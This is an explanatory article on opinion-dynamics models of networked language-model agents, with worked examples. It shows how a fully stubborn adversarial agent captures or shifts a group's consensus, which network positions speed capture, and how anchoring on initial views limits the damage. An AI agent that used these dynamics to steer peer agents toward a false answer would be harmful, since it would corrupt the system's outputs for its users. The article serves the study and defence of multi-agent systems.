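# Opinion-dynamics models of language-model agent networks, and how a stubborn adversary shifts the outcome

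## Networks of language-model agents and the averaging model of opinion

Opinion dynamics is the study of how the views in a group change as its members hear from one another. Social psychologists and statisticians wrote its basic equations between the 1950s and the 1970s to describe small groups and panels of experts. In the 2020s engineers began to build groups of AI programs that send each other messages and revise their answers. Researchers have started to apply the same equations to these groups, partly because, if the equations hold, a designer can predict where a group will end up, how many rounds of discussion it needs, and how much damage one member can do by never changing its answer.

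### Agents, rounds and networks

A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of language from a very large collection of writing and produces text in reply to text. A language-model agent is a language model working on a task, with standing instructions (the system prompt) and some record of what has happened so far. It receives messages and writes replies or takes actions such as operating a web browser. Several agents can share a job. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group trip, where one agent compares flights, another handles the hotel and a third negotiates what the travellers want.

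Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used an early and much simpler set-up in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They gave the same question to several copies of one chatbot, and each copy answered alone. They then ran repeated deliberation rounds. In each round, they pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated response.

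One of their puzzles concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Working alone, the first copy counted 225 gems and the second counted 595, the correct total. After the copies read each other's work, the second kept its answer, while the first corrected its number of rubies but made a mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. After one more pass, the first copy also answered 595.

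When three copies debated for two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose to about 82%, from 67% for one copy alone. A majority vote among copies that exchanged no messages reached 69%, so exchanging messages improved accuracy beyond what extra copies alone achieved. Du and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees agreement in such a debate, but the copies almost always ended on one answer.

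Later experiments keep this design and take more measurements. Abedini and colleagues run ten rounds after the solo answer, and in every round each agent writes down its reasoning, its answer and a set of probabilities over the options, for example 10% on A and 80% on B. The equations treat those probabilities as the agent's opinion. An opinion in this sense is a number, or a set of probabilities, that represents how far the agent favours an answer in a given round, and it does not imply inner conviction. The solo answer matters a good deal because it is the only record of what each agent would have written without influence from the others.

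Systems differ in how they choose the group's final answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) defines a procedure that uses the majority answer after the last round. Opinion models track the agents' opinions but do not include this final vote.

A network represents who reads whom, with a node for each agent and a link for each channel between two of them. Two layouts are common. In a star, one agent (the hub) has a link to every other agent, and each of the others (the leaves) has a link only to the hub. In a complete network, every agent has a link to every other. Abedini and colleagues treat these as the two extremes, with the star representing central routing and the complete network representing open discussion. With six agents, a star needs five links and a complete network needs fifteen. However, a leaf's view can reach another leaf in a star only through the hub, which takes two rounds.

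### The DeGroot model

Most of this work starts from an averaging equation. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces its first version to the social psychologist John French in 1956. French wanted to measure social power, meaning one person's ability to move the opinion the group ends up sharing. In his model, each person adopts the plain average of the opinions they can see, including their own. He had to assume that opinion lies along a single line and can be measured like a length, an assumption Robert Dahl singled out when he described French's approach in *The Concept of Power* (1957).

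The statistician Morris DeGroot generalised the rule in 1974. His problem was a panel of experts, each with their own probabilities for the outcomes of some experiment, who need one shared set of probabilities. DeGroot let the experts weight each other unequally, and he let an opinion be a whole set of probabilities instead of one number. That second change happens to suit language-model agents answering multiple-choice questions. The rule simply runs on each option separately. (The idea was evidently in the air: Noorazar (2020), in *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics*, notes that Lehrer published an identical model two years later.)

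Write x_i(t) for the opinion of agent i at round t. The DeGroot model is

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

or, with all the opinions in one column x and all the weights in one table W,

x(t+1) = W x(t).

The influence weight w_ij is the weight agent i gives agent j's opinion when it revises its own. Each agent's weights, including the one on its own current opinion, are zero or positive and sum to 1. If i does not read j, w_ij is zero. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of the indices.

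Because the weights sum to 1, the same rule can be written as a change in opinion. In each round, agent i's opinion moves by the sum of w_ij (x_j − x_i) over everyone it reads. Each neighbour's pull is proportional to its weight and to the distance between its opinion and agent i's, so a distant opinion pulls harder than a near one of equal weight. People and language models may or may not behave this way.

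No language-model agent does this arithmetic. Abedini and colleagues state that their agents only exchange text, and that the researchers estimate the weights afterwards by fitting equations to the reported opinions. Yazici and colleagues instead write the weights into the system prompts, so that a "self-confident" agent is instructed to rely 80% on its own previous view. Whether a model follows such an instruction has to be measured.

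### Where the group settles

For example, suppose three agents, A, B and C, are connected in a line. A and C each read only B, and B reads both. A gives a weight of 0.5 to its own opinion and 0.5 to B's. B gives 0.25 to A's, 0.5 to its own and 0.25 to C's. C gives 0.5 to B's and 0.5 to its own. Their starting opinions are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, which could be the probability each one assigns to some claim.

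| Round | A | B | C | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4625 | 0.45 | 0.4375 | 0.025 |

The group's opinions are converging to 0.45. The unweighted mean of the starting opinions is 0.53, so the discussion has moved the result toward B, which started with the lowest opinion and is in the middle of the network.

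The reason is that one weighted average of the three opinions never changes. Its weights are numbers π_A, π_B and π_C that sum to 1. Each agent's number is the sum, over everyone who listens to it (including itself), of the listener's number times the weight that listener gives it. In symbols, π_j = π_1 w_1j + π_2 w_2j + … + π_n w_nj. For the line, these numbers are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. (For A, half of its own 1/4 plus a quarter of B's 1/2 is 1/4.) Because the numbers satisfy this equation, the weighted average is the same after a round as before it. It starts at 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45. If the agents ever agree, the average equals the opinion they share, so they can only agree on 0.45.

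The numbers π are the agents' influence shares, a modern version of French's social power. An agent's share depends on its position in the network and the weights on the links, but not on its opinion. An agent gains more influence from a reader who is influential than from one whom everybody ignores.

All this assumes that the agents eventually agree, which they don't always do. If two agents start at 0.8 and 0.2 and each copies the other, giving its own opinion no weight, they will swap those values forever. Two subgroups that never read each other will each settle on their own opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if every agent gives itself some weight, the group reaches consensus from any starting point exactly when at least one agent can reach all the others, directly or through a chain of readers. Noorazar cites an equivalent test by Berger that also covers agents with no self-weight.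 Some power of W must have a column with no zeros, which means that after that many rounds one agent's starting opinion has influenced every agent's opinion. A fully stubborn agent, one whose opinion never changes, can satisfy these conditions by itself.

The line is also a small star, with B as the hub. Abedini and colleagues derive the hub's share of the outcome for a star of any size. If every agent gives half its weight to its own opinion, and each leaf gives the other half to the hub, the hub's share is 1/2 no matter how many leaves there are. In a star of six agents whose hub weights the leaves equally, each of the five leaves has a share of 1/10. In a complete network of six agents that all weight each other equally, each agent's share is 1/6.

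Reaching consensus does not by itself make a group's opinion more accurate. Suppose the starting opinions are independent, equally noisy guesses at some true value. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, give the error variance of the group's weighted average as the sum of each agent's squared share times that agent's own variance. For the line, this is 0.375 of a single agent's variance, slightly worse than the 0.333 from a plain mean without discussion. For very large groups, Jackson and Golub (2020), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove that opinions converge to the truth if and only if the most influential agent's share shrinks to zero as the group grows. The star above does not meet this condition, because its hub's share does not shrink to zero as leaves are added.

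### How fast it gets there

In the table, the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in one round and then halves every round after that. Both changes come from the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of opinions without changing its shape.

Our line has three such patterns. When all three agents hold the same opinion, a round changes nothing, so the factor is 1. When A is as far above B as C is below, the factor is 0.5. When A and C agree and B is equally far from zero on the opposite side, the factor is 0, and the pattern vanishes after one round. The starting opinions combine 0.45 of the first pattern, 0.1 of the second and 0.25 of the third. The biggest disagreement, between B and the other two, therefore disappears after one round, leaving the split between A and C, which halves every round.

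In any group that reaches consensus, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to agreement. The second-largest in absolute value, λ₂, corresponds to the disagreement that fades most slowly, so it determines the long-run speed of convergence. Yazici and colleagues use it to calculate a halving time of ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds for that disagreement. The halving time is one round when |λ₂| is 0.5 and about 6.6 rounds when it is 0.9. At 0.9, roughly a third of that disagreement would remain at the end of a ten-round experiment.

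More links generally mean a smaller second eigenvalue. It reaches zero only in a complete network where every agent uses the same set of weights, and there the whole group agrees after one round. If each agent instead reserves a fraction s of its weight for its own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over the whole group, itself included, the second eigenvalue is s. The rate that Abedini and colleagues state for a star bounds the hub's distance from consensus. With self-weights of one half, that rate is zero, so the hub reaches consensus after one round, as B does in the table. The leaves take longer because their differences from each other fade only as fast as their own self-weight allows.

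Changing the weights can change the group's final opinion without changing how fast it converges. If the same line uses French's original weights, so that B weights all three opinions equally, the influence shares become 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the group settles at about 0.49 instead of 0.45. The second eigenvalue, which sets the speed, is still 0.5.

### What the averaging rule takes for granted

An average never falls outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so in the DeGroot model the highest opinion in the group can never rise and the lowest can never fall. The range between them is the convex hull of the opinions. The three agents in the line, for example, can never leave the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Some models of human groups drop this restriction by allowing negative weights, which represent agents that push each other away. Razaq and Altafini show that such a group can settle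 into two opposed camps.

It is not obvious whether language models stay inside the hull. Du and colleagues report cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still finished on the right one. Averaging can produce this result if the copies made different mistakes and each gave the right answer a strong second place, but not if they all favoured the same wrong answer. A model that works the problem again can reach the right answer even then.

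Once the weights are set, the rule also makes the final opinions depend only on the starting opinions. It has no term for the topic or for anything a model learned in training. If the same network starts from the same numbers on bitcoin and on veganism, the DeGroot model predicts the same final number for both. Yazici and colleagues ran discussions on both topics, and this prediction matched the results least well of those the model makes.

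*The DeGroot Learning Model*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Wolitzky (2022), describes the weights as constant over time, so B gives A's opinion a weight of one quarter whether A offers a proof or a bare assertion. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights leave out rhetorical dominance, verbosity and persuasive wording, all of which they regard as typical of language models. Modellers of human groups have loosened this assumption. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, which Noorazar describes, an agent averages only the opinions within a certain distance of its own. Those weights depend on how far apart the opinions are, and the argument behind an opinion still has no effect. In the treasure-chest puzzle, the first copy corrected its count of the rubies after reading the second copy's working, and it is hard to see how a fixed weight would describe that.

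## What a fully stubborn agent does to a network that only averages

In the same line of three agents, A and B now start at 1 and C starts at 0. If all three average, C has a quarter of the influence and the group settles at 0.75. If C instead puts all its weight on itself, the group ends at 0, even though B still gives C a weight of only 0.25 and A still doesn't read C at all.

An agent like C is fully stubborn, meaning its opinion never changes. In the DeGroot model, it gives a weight of 1 to its own opinion and 0 to everyone else's. Noorazar warns that the field's vocabulary is unsettled. Other papers call such an agent a leader, a media source or an inflexible agent, and "closed-minded" sometimes means fully stubborn and sometimes means only that the agent ignores opinions far from its own.

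### Stubborn, persuasive, two-faced or right

When the other agents only average, a lone attacker's stubbornness determines where the group ends up, and its persuasiveness affects only how fast the group gets there. Stubbornness describes how an agent responds to others, while persuasiveness is the weight others give it in their updates. If B lowers its weight on C from 0.25 to 0.01 and adds the difference to its weight on itself, C becomes barely persuasive. A and B still end at 0, but the gap halves only about every hundred rounds.

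An influential agent that listens a little moves the group a limited distance. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) models "forceful" agents, who influence the people they meet without being influenced in return, but take in some information from a few others. The group still reaches a consensus, and the paper bounds how far it can land from the result without forceful agents. The worst cases arise when forceful agents listen only to people who have probably already absorbed the forceful agents' own information. C would be in that position if it gave B 5% of its weight, and the line would then settle at 0.23. At 1%, it would settle at 0.06. The outcome therefore changes gradually as C approaches full stubbornness, and a nearly stubborn agent does almost as much damage as a fully stubborn one.

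The attackers that Abedini and colleagues describe can be authoritative, persuasive and stubborn all at once, so we can't tell from a successful attack alone which of these traits made it succeed.

An agent might also tell different peers different things. Distributed-computing researchers call an agent that can do this Byzantine. A fully stubborn agent in the averaging model shows the same opinion to all its readers. If the hub B instead reports 1 to A and 0 to C in every round, A ends at 1 and C at 0, and we have to treat B as two stubborn agents in the calculation.

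An agent can also be fully stubborn whether its opinion is true or false. In the treasure-chest puzzle from Du and colleagues, one copy kept its correct total of 595 and the other came to agree with it. A fully stubborn agent that started at 595 would have produced the same transcript. Only a sound objection would reveal the difference, because an honest agent would then change its answer. The capture result below applies equally to a liar and to the one member who got the sum right.

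### The capture result

A stubborn agent captures a network when all other agents end at its opinion. Abedini and colleagues state for language-model agents a result they credit to Friedkin and Johnsen (1990): a fully stubborn attacker captures the network if every other agent updates by averaging with fixed weights, none of them is stubborn or keeps returning to its first opinion, and the attacker's opinion reaches them all, directly or through a chain of readers. The starting opinions and the size of the group don't affect the result, and the attacker's weight with its readers only has to be above zero.

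The proof relies mainly on the fact that an average stays within the range of its inputs. An agent's gap is the distance between its opinion and the attacker's. No round can increase the largest gap, because each agent's new gap is at most a weighted average of old ones. An agent that reads the attacker also averages in a gap of zero, so its new opinion contains a portion of the attacker's. One round later, its own readers' opinions contain a portion too. If there are m other agents, all of their opinions contain some portion after at most m rounds. If the smallest portion is δ, the largest gap has then shrunk by at least the fraction δ. It shrinks by at least that fraction again in every further m rounds, so it goes to zero.

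In the line, A's opinion after two rounds contains one eighth of C's. The proof guarantees that the largest gap shrinks by at least an eighth every two rounds. (It actually shrinks faster.)

The formula gives the same answer and also covers several stubborn agents. Write x_a for the opinions of the ordinary agents and x_s for those of the stubborn ones. W_a holds the weights that ordinary agents give each other and themselves, and W_s the weights they give the stubborn agents. One round is

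x_a(t+1) = W_a x_a(t) + W_s x_s.

When the opinions stop moving, both sides contain the same x_a, and solving for it gives

x_a(∞) = (I − W_a)⁻¹ W_s x_s,

where I is the identity matrix. Abedini and colleagues assume that the inverse exists. Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues (2013), in *Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality*, derive the same formula for a connected network. There every agent has a path to a stubborn one, which makes every eigenvalue of W_a smaller than 1 in size. The inverse then exists, and the starting opinions of the ordinary agents fade away.

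With C stubborn, W_a has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.5), and W_s is the column (0, 0.25). The inverse of I − W_a has the rows (4, 4) and (2, 4). Multiplying it by W_s gives 1 for both A and B, so both end at C's opinion. If everyone held C's opinion, averaging would change nothing, so that state solves the equation. It is the only solution because the inverse exists.

Raising an agent's weight on its own current opinion slows convergence but doesn't change the endpoint. If A and B raise their self-weights from 0.5 to 0.9 and keep the proportions among their other weights, they still end at 0, but the gap shrinks by only about 3% a round.

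### Following an opinion back to its source

The formula can also be understood through a random walk. The walk starts at any agent and moves at each step to agent j with a probability equal to the weight the current agent gives j. It stops when it meets a stubborn agent. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, prove that an agent's final opinion is the average of the stubborn agents' opinions, each weighted by the probability that a walk from the agent meets that stubborn agent first.

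The walk runs from listener to speaker, so it traces an opinion back to its source. In the voter model, where an agent copies one randomly chosen neighbour, the walk follows the actual chain of copying. It goes from the agent to the one it copied, then to the one that agent had copied earlier, and so on until it reaches an agent that never copied anyone. In the averaging model, the walk is only a way to calculate the result, but the probabilities play the same role.

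With one stubborn agent, the walk can end only at that agent. In a finite group where everyone has a path to the stubborn agent, the walk reaches it with probability 1, so the agent captures the group.

The walk also explains the delay. With A and B starting at 1 and C fixed at 0, A's opinion after ten rounds equals the probability that a ten-step walk from A hasn't reached C, which is about 25%. The walk takes an average of eight steps to reach C from A and six from B.

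### How long capture takes

Here are the same opinions round by round.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |

After the first few rounds, the gap shrinks by about 15% per round because the largest eigenvalue of W_a is 0.854. The network converges to the stubborn agent's opinion in the limit, but after ten rounds a quarter of A's initial gap remains.

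An attacker that cares only about the group's answer doesn't need capture, because a vote can turn much sooner. If each agent votes for the claim when its opinion is above 0.5, C has a majority from round 4 and a unanimous group from round 6.

The stubborn agent's position in the network strongly affects how quickly the other agents move toward its opinion. Suppose there are six agents, one fully stubborn at 0 and the other five starting at 1. Each of the five keeps half its weight on its own opinion and spreads the other half evenly over the agents it reads.

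| Attacker's position | Long-run shrinkage per round | Others after 3 rounds | Others after 10 rounds | All others below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 50% | 0.13 | 0.001 | Round 2 |
| Complete network | 10% | 0.73 | 0.35 | Round 7 |
| Leaf of a star | about 5% | 0.81 (hub), 0.90 (leaves) | 0.55 (hub), 0.62 (leaves) | Round 14 |

Abedini and colleagues explain the order by noting that a stubborn hub ends all exchange among the leaves, so they have only the hub's opinion to read. A stubborn leaf competes with the other leaves for the hub's weight, and its opinion reaches them only through the hub. Under these weights, a stubborn leaf wouldn't change any votes in a ten-round discussion, although the theorem guarantees that the whole group eventually converges to its opinion.

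In the complete network, differences among the five ordinary agents shrink by 60% a round, while their average distance from the attacker's opinion shrinks by only 10%. The agents therefore quickly come to agree with one another, then drift together toward it. If the discussion stopped as soon as they broadly agreed, they would still be near the start of that drift.

Ghaderi and Srikant show how this scales with group size when agents give no weight to their own current opinion. Without a stubborn agent, a complete network gets close to agreement in a number of rounds that doesn't grow with the group. One fully stubborn agent in a group of n makes the time grow at least in proportion to n − 1, because each of the others gives it only 1/(n − 1) of its weight. In a ring, where each agent reads only its two neighbours, this time grows with the square of group size. For eleven agents, the gap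 between the stubborn agent and the others falls to a little over a third of its original size in 10 rounds in the complete network and about 25 in the ring.

### A second stubborn agent

If A is also fixed at 1, while C stays at 0, only B still updates its opinion. B settles where 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × B + 0.25 × 0 = B, which is 0.5. If B instead gives C three times as much weight as A, it settles at 0.25. B's starting opinion has no effect on either result. The walk from B ends at A or C, with odds equal to the ratio of the weights B gives them.

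So a single opponent who also refuses to move is enough to prevent capture. A second stubborn agent with the same opinion as the first doesn't change the endpoint, but it brings capture sooner. Ghaderi and Srikant point out that adding fully stubborn agents makes a network converge faster even when their opinions differ. With the opponent present, the network doesn't reach consensus, but B reaches a compromise sooner, halving its distance to its final opinion every round where before it closed about 15% of it.

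When the agents form a longer line, with the two ends fixed at 0 and 1 and everyone else weighting both neighbours equally, the final opinions in between are evenly spaced. Vassio and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit in which stubborn agents are fixed voltages, links are resistors, and every other agent's final opinion is the voltage at its node.

When stubborn agents oppose each other, their positions in the network affect where the others' opinions end up as well as how fast they get there. In the star of six, if one leaf is stubborn at 0 and another at 1, the remaining four agents end at 0.5. If the agent at 1 is the hub instead, the other four end at 1. Vassio and colleagues measure an agent's importance by how far the others' opinions would rise if it were fixed at 1, given the agents already fixed at 0.

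In the models so far, all agents update together and read everyone they have a link to. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, instead let agents meet one at a time at random. In their simplest case, one ordinary agent repeatedly meets one of two stubborn agents, whose opinions are 0 and 1, with equal chance and moves halfway toward the opinion of whichever it met. Its opinion never settles, and over a long period its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If a system of language-model agents exchanges messages at irregular times, a snapshot of one agent's opinion could therefore be misleading even under a pure averaging rule. When there is only one stubborn opinion, the ordinary agents still converge to it despite the random meetings.

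### Zealots on lattices and stubborn agents on networks

Physicists studied stubborn agents before engineers did. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, traces the idea of the zealot to Galam and Moscovici (1991), to Galam (1997), who wrote of "biased individuals", and to Mobilia's 2003 paper, *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* That paper places one zealot among infinitely many voters on a grid. On a line or a flat grid, the whole population moves toward full agreement with the zealot. In three or more dimensions, the zealot's influence depends on distance, and the zealot can't win everyone over.

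The difference arises because a random walk on an infinite flat grid eventually reaches any given point, but in three dimensions it may never do so. A walk on a finite group can't wander off forever, so this limit doesn't apply to the capture result for six agents. Mobilia's zealot was also not fully stubborn, since it favoured one opinion but its neighbours could still change its mind.

*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) later put zealots on both sides. It reports that a few are enough to prevent consensus permanently, and that equal numbers on each side keep the average split at one half. The fraction of zealots needed to keep the population near an even split shrinks as one over the square root of the population's size.

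Economists and engineers then moved from grids to arbitrary finite networks. Besides the papers above, Yildiz, Ozdaglar and colleagues published *Binary Opinion Dynamics with Stubborn Agents* in 2013, which Noorazar lists as a study of how stubborn agents with opposing views affect convergence. Most of these researchers had parties, media outlets or advertisers in mind and were mainly interested in competition. Ghaderi and Srikant mention capture by a single agent in one sentence after their main lemma, and Acemoglu and colleagues put it in a remark. It was a corner case for societies with many stubborn agents, and it became a central result only when Abedini and colleagues asked what one compromised agent could do to a small group of otherwise agreeable ones.

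### How well the premises fit language models

The attacker's stubbornness is the easiest premise to satisfy, but it isn't guaranteed. A program that sends the same text every round is fully stubborn. In the threat model of Abedini and colleagues, however, the attacker is a language model prompted to be malicious, with the same reasoning ability as its peers, so it might soften its position. The 5% and 1% cases show that a little softening moves the endpoint only somewhat, so the result is still useful when the attacker is slightly less than fully stubborn.

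It is also plausible that the attacker can reach every agent, since everyone has a path to the attacker in a star or a complete network. The attacker needn't know the layout to benefit from it. It is doubtful that the hub will always relay the attacker's claim, because a language model writing a summary for the leaves may drop it altogether, whereas an averaging hub passes on a portion of every opinion it hears. Acemoglu and colleagues note that agents whom no stubborn agent can reach agree among themselves.

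Fixed weights are harder to accept. They imply that the attacker's tenth repetition moves an agent's opinion by the same fraction of the distance between them as its first. The proof still works if the weights vary, provided they stay above some positive floor, but it fails without one. If the five ordinary agents in the complete network halve the weight they give the attacker every round because they have heard the claim before, their opinions fall from 1 and level off at about 0.81. Repetition could instead make a model give the attacker more weight, and the theorem can't be used to predict which of these happens.

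The attacker's pull also may not grow as its opinion gets further from the group's. In models where agents ignore opinions too far from their own, an attacker at 0 facing a group at 1 moves nobody. Noorazar describes one study of such a model in which sending the attacker's signal more often sometimes won over fewer agents, and another in which the manipulator steers agents by changing its own opinion strategically. Full stubbornness therefore isn't obviously the best attack when agents don't simply average. Reynolds and Tudisco (2023), in *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks*, depart from plain averaging in another way, by making agents with extreme opinions harder to move than moderate ones.

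The premise that no other agent is fixed looks the weakest, because a language model rereads its system prompt, and often its own first answer, every time it writes. Abedini and colleagues give fixed system instructions as a reason to prefer a model with attachment to initial beliefs, and they treat the purely agreeable group as a baseline. Transcripts offer a way to check this. Abedini and colleagues report that discussions usually reach a steady state in fewer than ten rounds, whereas under pure averaging a group facing a stubborn leaf should still be moving at that point. If the group has stopped well short of the attacker's opinion, slow capture is a poor explanation, and something is probably holding the other agents in place.

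In earlier work on opinion dynamics, Ghaderi and Srikant treat an agent that keeps some weight on its initial opinion as an ordinary agent linked to an extra node whose opinion is fixed at that initial value. A network of five such agents and one attacker therefore has six fixed opinions, only one of which is the attacker's.

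## The attacker's share of the outcome when other agents hold on to their own views

In the line of three agents, C stays at 0 and pure averaging brings A and B down from 1 to 0. If A and B instead keep a fifth of their weight on their starting opinions in every round and divide the other four fifths as before, A settles at about 0.71 and B at about 0.57. C still lowers both opinions a good deal, but no longer brings them to 0.

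The Friedkin–Johnsen model describes groups whose members hold on to their own views. It adds to the DeGroot model a permanent pull toward each agent's initial opinion. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) attributes this pull to outside conditions, such as a person's own characteristics, and not just to memory of the first opinion. These conditions produce the first opinion and keep acting on the person in every later period, alongside other people's opinions. This account suits a language-model agent because its system prompt is part of the input every time it writes.

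### Anchoring and inertia

Abedini and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, divide an agent's resistance to its peers into two parts. Anchoring, written γ, is the weight the agent keeps on its initial opinion at every round. Inertia, written α, is the weight it gives its current opinion, as against its neighbours', in the rest of the update. One round is

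x_i(t+1) = γ x_i(0) + (1 − γ) [α x_i(t) + (1 − α) P_i(t)],

where P_i(t) is the weighted average of the opinions agent i reads. An agent's weight on its own current opinion, which was one of the w's in the DeGroot model, now has its own letter. Setting γ to 0 gives the DeGroot model back, and setting it to 1 gives a fully stubborn agent.

(The letters are a trap for anyone reading the older literature. Friedkin and Johnsen's α is the weight on everything except the anchor, so it corresponds to 1 − γ here.)

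For example, take an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75 that starts at 1 and reads only one neighbour, whose opinion stays at 0. Each round, the agent gives a weight of 0.2 to its initial opinion, 0.6 to its current opinion and 0.2 to the neighbour's. Its opinion goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.56, and levels off at 0.5.

Inertia keeps an agent at its current opinion, even if it has already adopted the attacker's, while anchoring always pulls it toward the same opinion. The two are easy to confuse in a transcript because both make an agent slow to change its answer.

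### Peer pull

Once opinions stop moving, x_i(t+1) and x_i(t) are the same number, x_i. Collecting the x_i terms on one side gives

x_i [1 − (1 − γ)α] = γ x_i(0) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) P_i.

Dividing by the bracket turns this into a simple weighted average,

x_i = (1 − ψ) x_i(0) + ψ P_i, with ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α].

The peer pull ψ is the weight of the neighbours' opinions in the agent's final opinion. In every round, the anchor has weight γ and the neighbours' opinions have weight (1 − γ)(1 − α), and ψ is the second weight divided by the sum of the two. In the example both weights are 0.2, so ψ is 0.5 and the agent's opinion settles halfway between its anchor and its neighbours' opinions.

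The formula predates its use for language models. Friedkin and Johnsen work out the case of two people, only one of whom can influence the other. The influenced person's opinion moves by a constant fraction of the initial gap between their opinions, and that fraction is ψ in different notation. Friedkin and Johnsen connect this result to a model already used often in experiments on attitude change.

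Here is ψ for a range of settings.

| Anchoring γ | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In the top row, inertia does not affect where an agent ends up, consistent with the earlier result that self-weight only slows a purely averaging group. Once there is any anchoring, inertia changes the endpoint, sometimes by a lot. Abedini and colleagues prove that ψ falls when either γ or α rises, provided γ is above zero.

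Inertia has this effect because, in this equation, α weakens the neighbours' pull in every round but not the anchor's. If an agent instead kept a fraction α of its current opinion and divided the rest between its anchor and its neighbours, inertia would slow both pulls equally, α would cancel, and ψ would be 1 − γ. It isn't obvious which form of the equation suits a language model better.

Final opinions alone are not enough to estimate γ and α separately. An agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75 reaches the same final opinion as one with γ = 0.5 and α = 0, because ψ is 0.5 for both. If the neighbour's opinion is fixed, the second agent gets there in one round and the first takes several, so estimating γ and α also requires opinions from the intermediate rounds.

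### Why the group ends in a compromise

An anchored group can reach consensus only if all its anchored agents started with the same opinion. If the group agreed on an opinion c, the average opinion of every agent's neighbours would also be c, and the equation for an anchored agent's final opinion would reduce to x_i(0) = c.

Reynolds and Tudisco call the result a compromise. They describe each agent as having a penalty that depends on its distance from its neighbours' opinions and from its own conviction. At the final opinions, no agent can lower its penalty by changing only its own opinion. The penalty is another way to describe the same balance, and the equation can fit even if no language model calculates it.

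Benign agents still disagree at the end, by a predictable amount. Abedini and colleagues model a complete network in which every agent reads the same weighted average of the whole group, so two benign agents finish with different opinions only because their anchors differ. The final gap between them is 1 − ψ times the initial gap, and the attacker has no effect on it. At ψ = 0.5, agents that start at 0.9 and 0.5 finish 0.2 apart.

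*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states that opinions settle if every agent can reach every other through the network and at least one is anchored. The final opinions are then V x(0), where x(0) lists the initial opinions and V is a table of weights whose rows each sum to 1. Friedkin and Johnsen read the entry in row i and column j as the total effect of j's initial opinion on i's final one, including influence through other agents. Every final opinion is therefore a weighted average of the initial ones and stays inside their convex hull.

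Friedkin and Johnsen were interested in an old dispute among sociologists. One camp studied how groups pull deviant members into line, and the other studied why disagreements last. They argued that one process could produce both outcomes, depending on how widely the initial opinions vary and who influences whom. In their model, consensus is the limiting case as the weight on agents' initial opinions shrinks to zero.

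Anchoring also limits errors that no attacker introduced. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent a numerical record of its opinion and updates it after every message. With gradual forgetting turned on, each update is exactly a Friedkin–Johnsen step. Each of the four models tested, from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, distorted opinions in its own way as messages carried those opinions between agents. In groups without anchoring, uneven distortions compounded into a confidently wrong consensus, while anchored groups of the same models ended close to the value the undistorted equation predicts.

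To see why from the equation, suppose all agents start at the same opinion and every reading adds a small error d in the same direction. An anchored group settles ψd/(1 − ψ) away from its starting opinion, which is d at ψ = 0.5 and 9d at ψ = 0.9. Without anchoring, the group moves by d every round until it reaches the end of the scale. Because the update includes anchoring by design, we can't tell from this result whether language models anchor on their own.

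### The share for a hub, a member and a leaf

The attacker's share is how far the group's final average opinion moves per unit of change in the attacker's opinion. Abedini and colleagues derive it for three positions, assuming a fully stubborn attacker and the same ψ for all benign agents. An agent that can read both the attacker and other agents gives the attacker a weight of w_a.

The quickest way to derive the attacker's share is to raise its opinion by one unit and track how the benign agents' final opinions change. Their initial opinions stay fixed, so each benign agent's final opinion changes by ψ times the average change in the opinions it reads.

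When the attacker is the hub of a star, the N − 1 leaves read only the attacker, and each moves by ψ. The attacker itself has moved by 1, so its share is [1 + (N − 1)ψ]/N. The weight w_a doesn't appear because the leaves have no other neighbor to weigh against the attacker.

In a complete network, all benign agents move by the same amount, m. Each reads an average in which the attacker has weight w_a and the benign agents have the rest, which gives

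m = ψ [w_a + (1 − w_a) m], and so m = ψ w_a / [1 − ψ(1 − w_a)].

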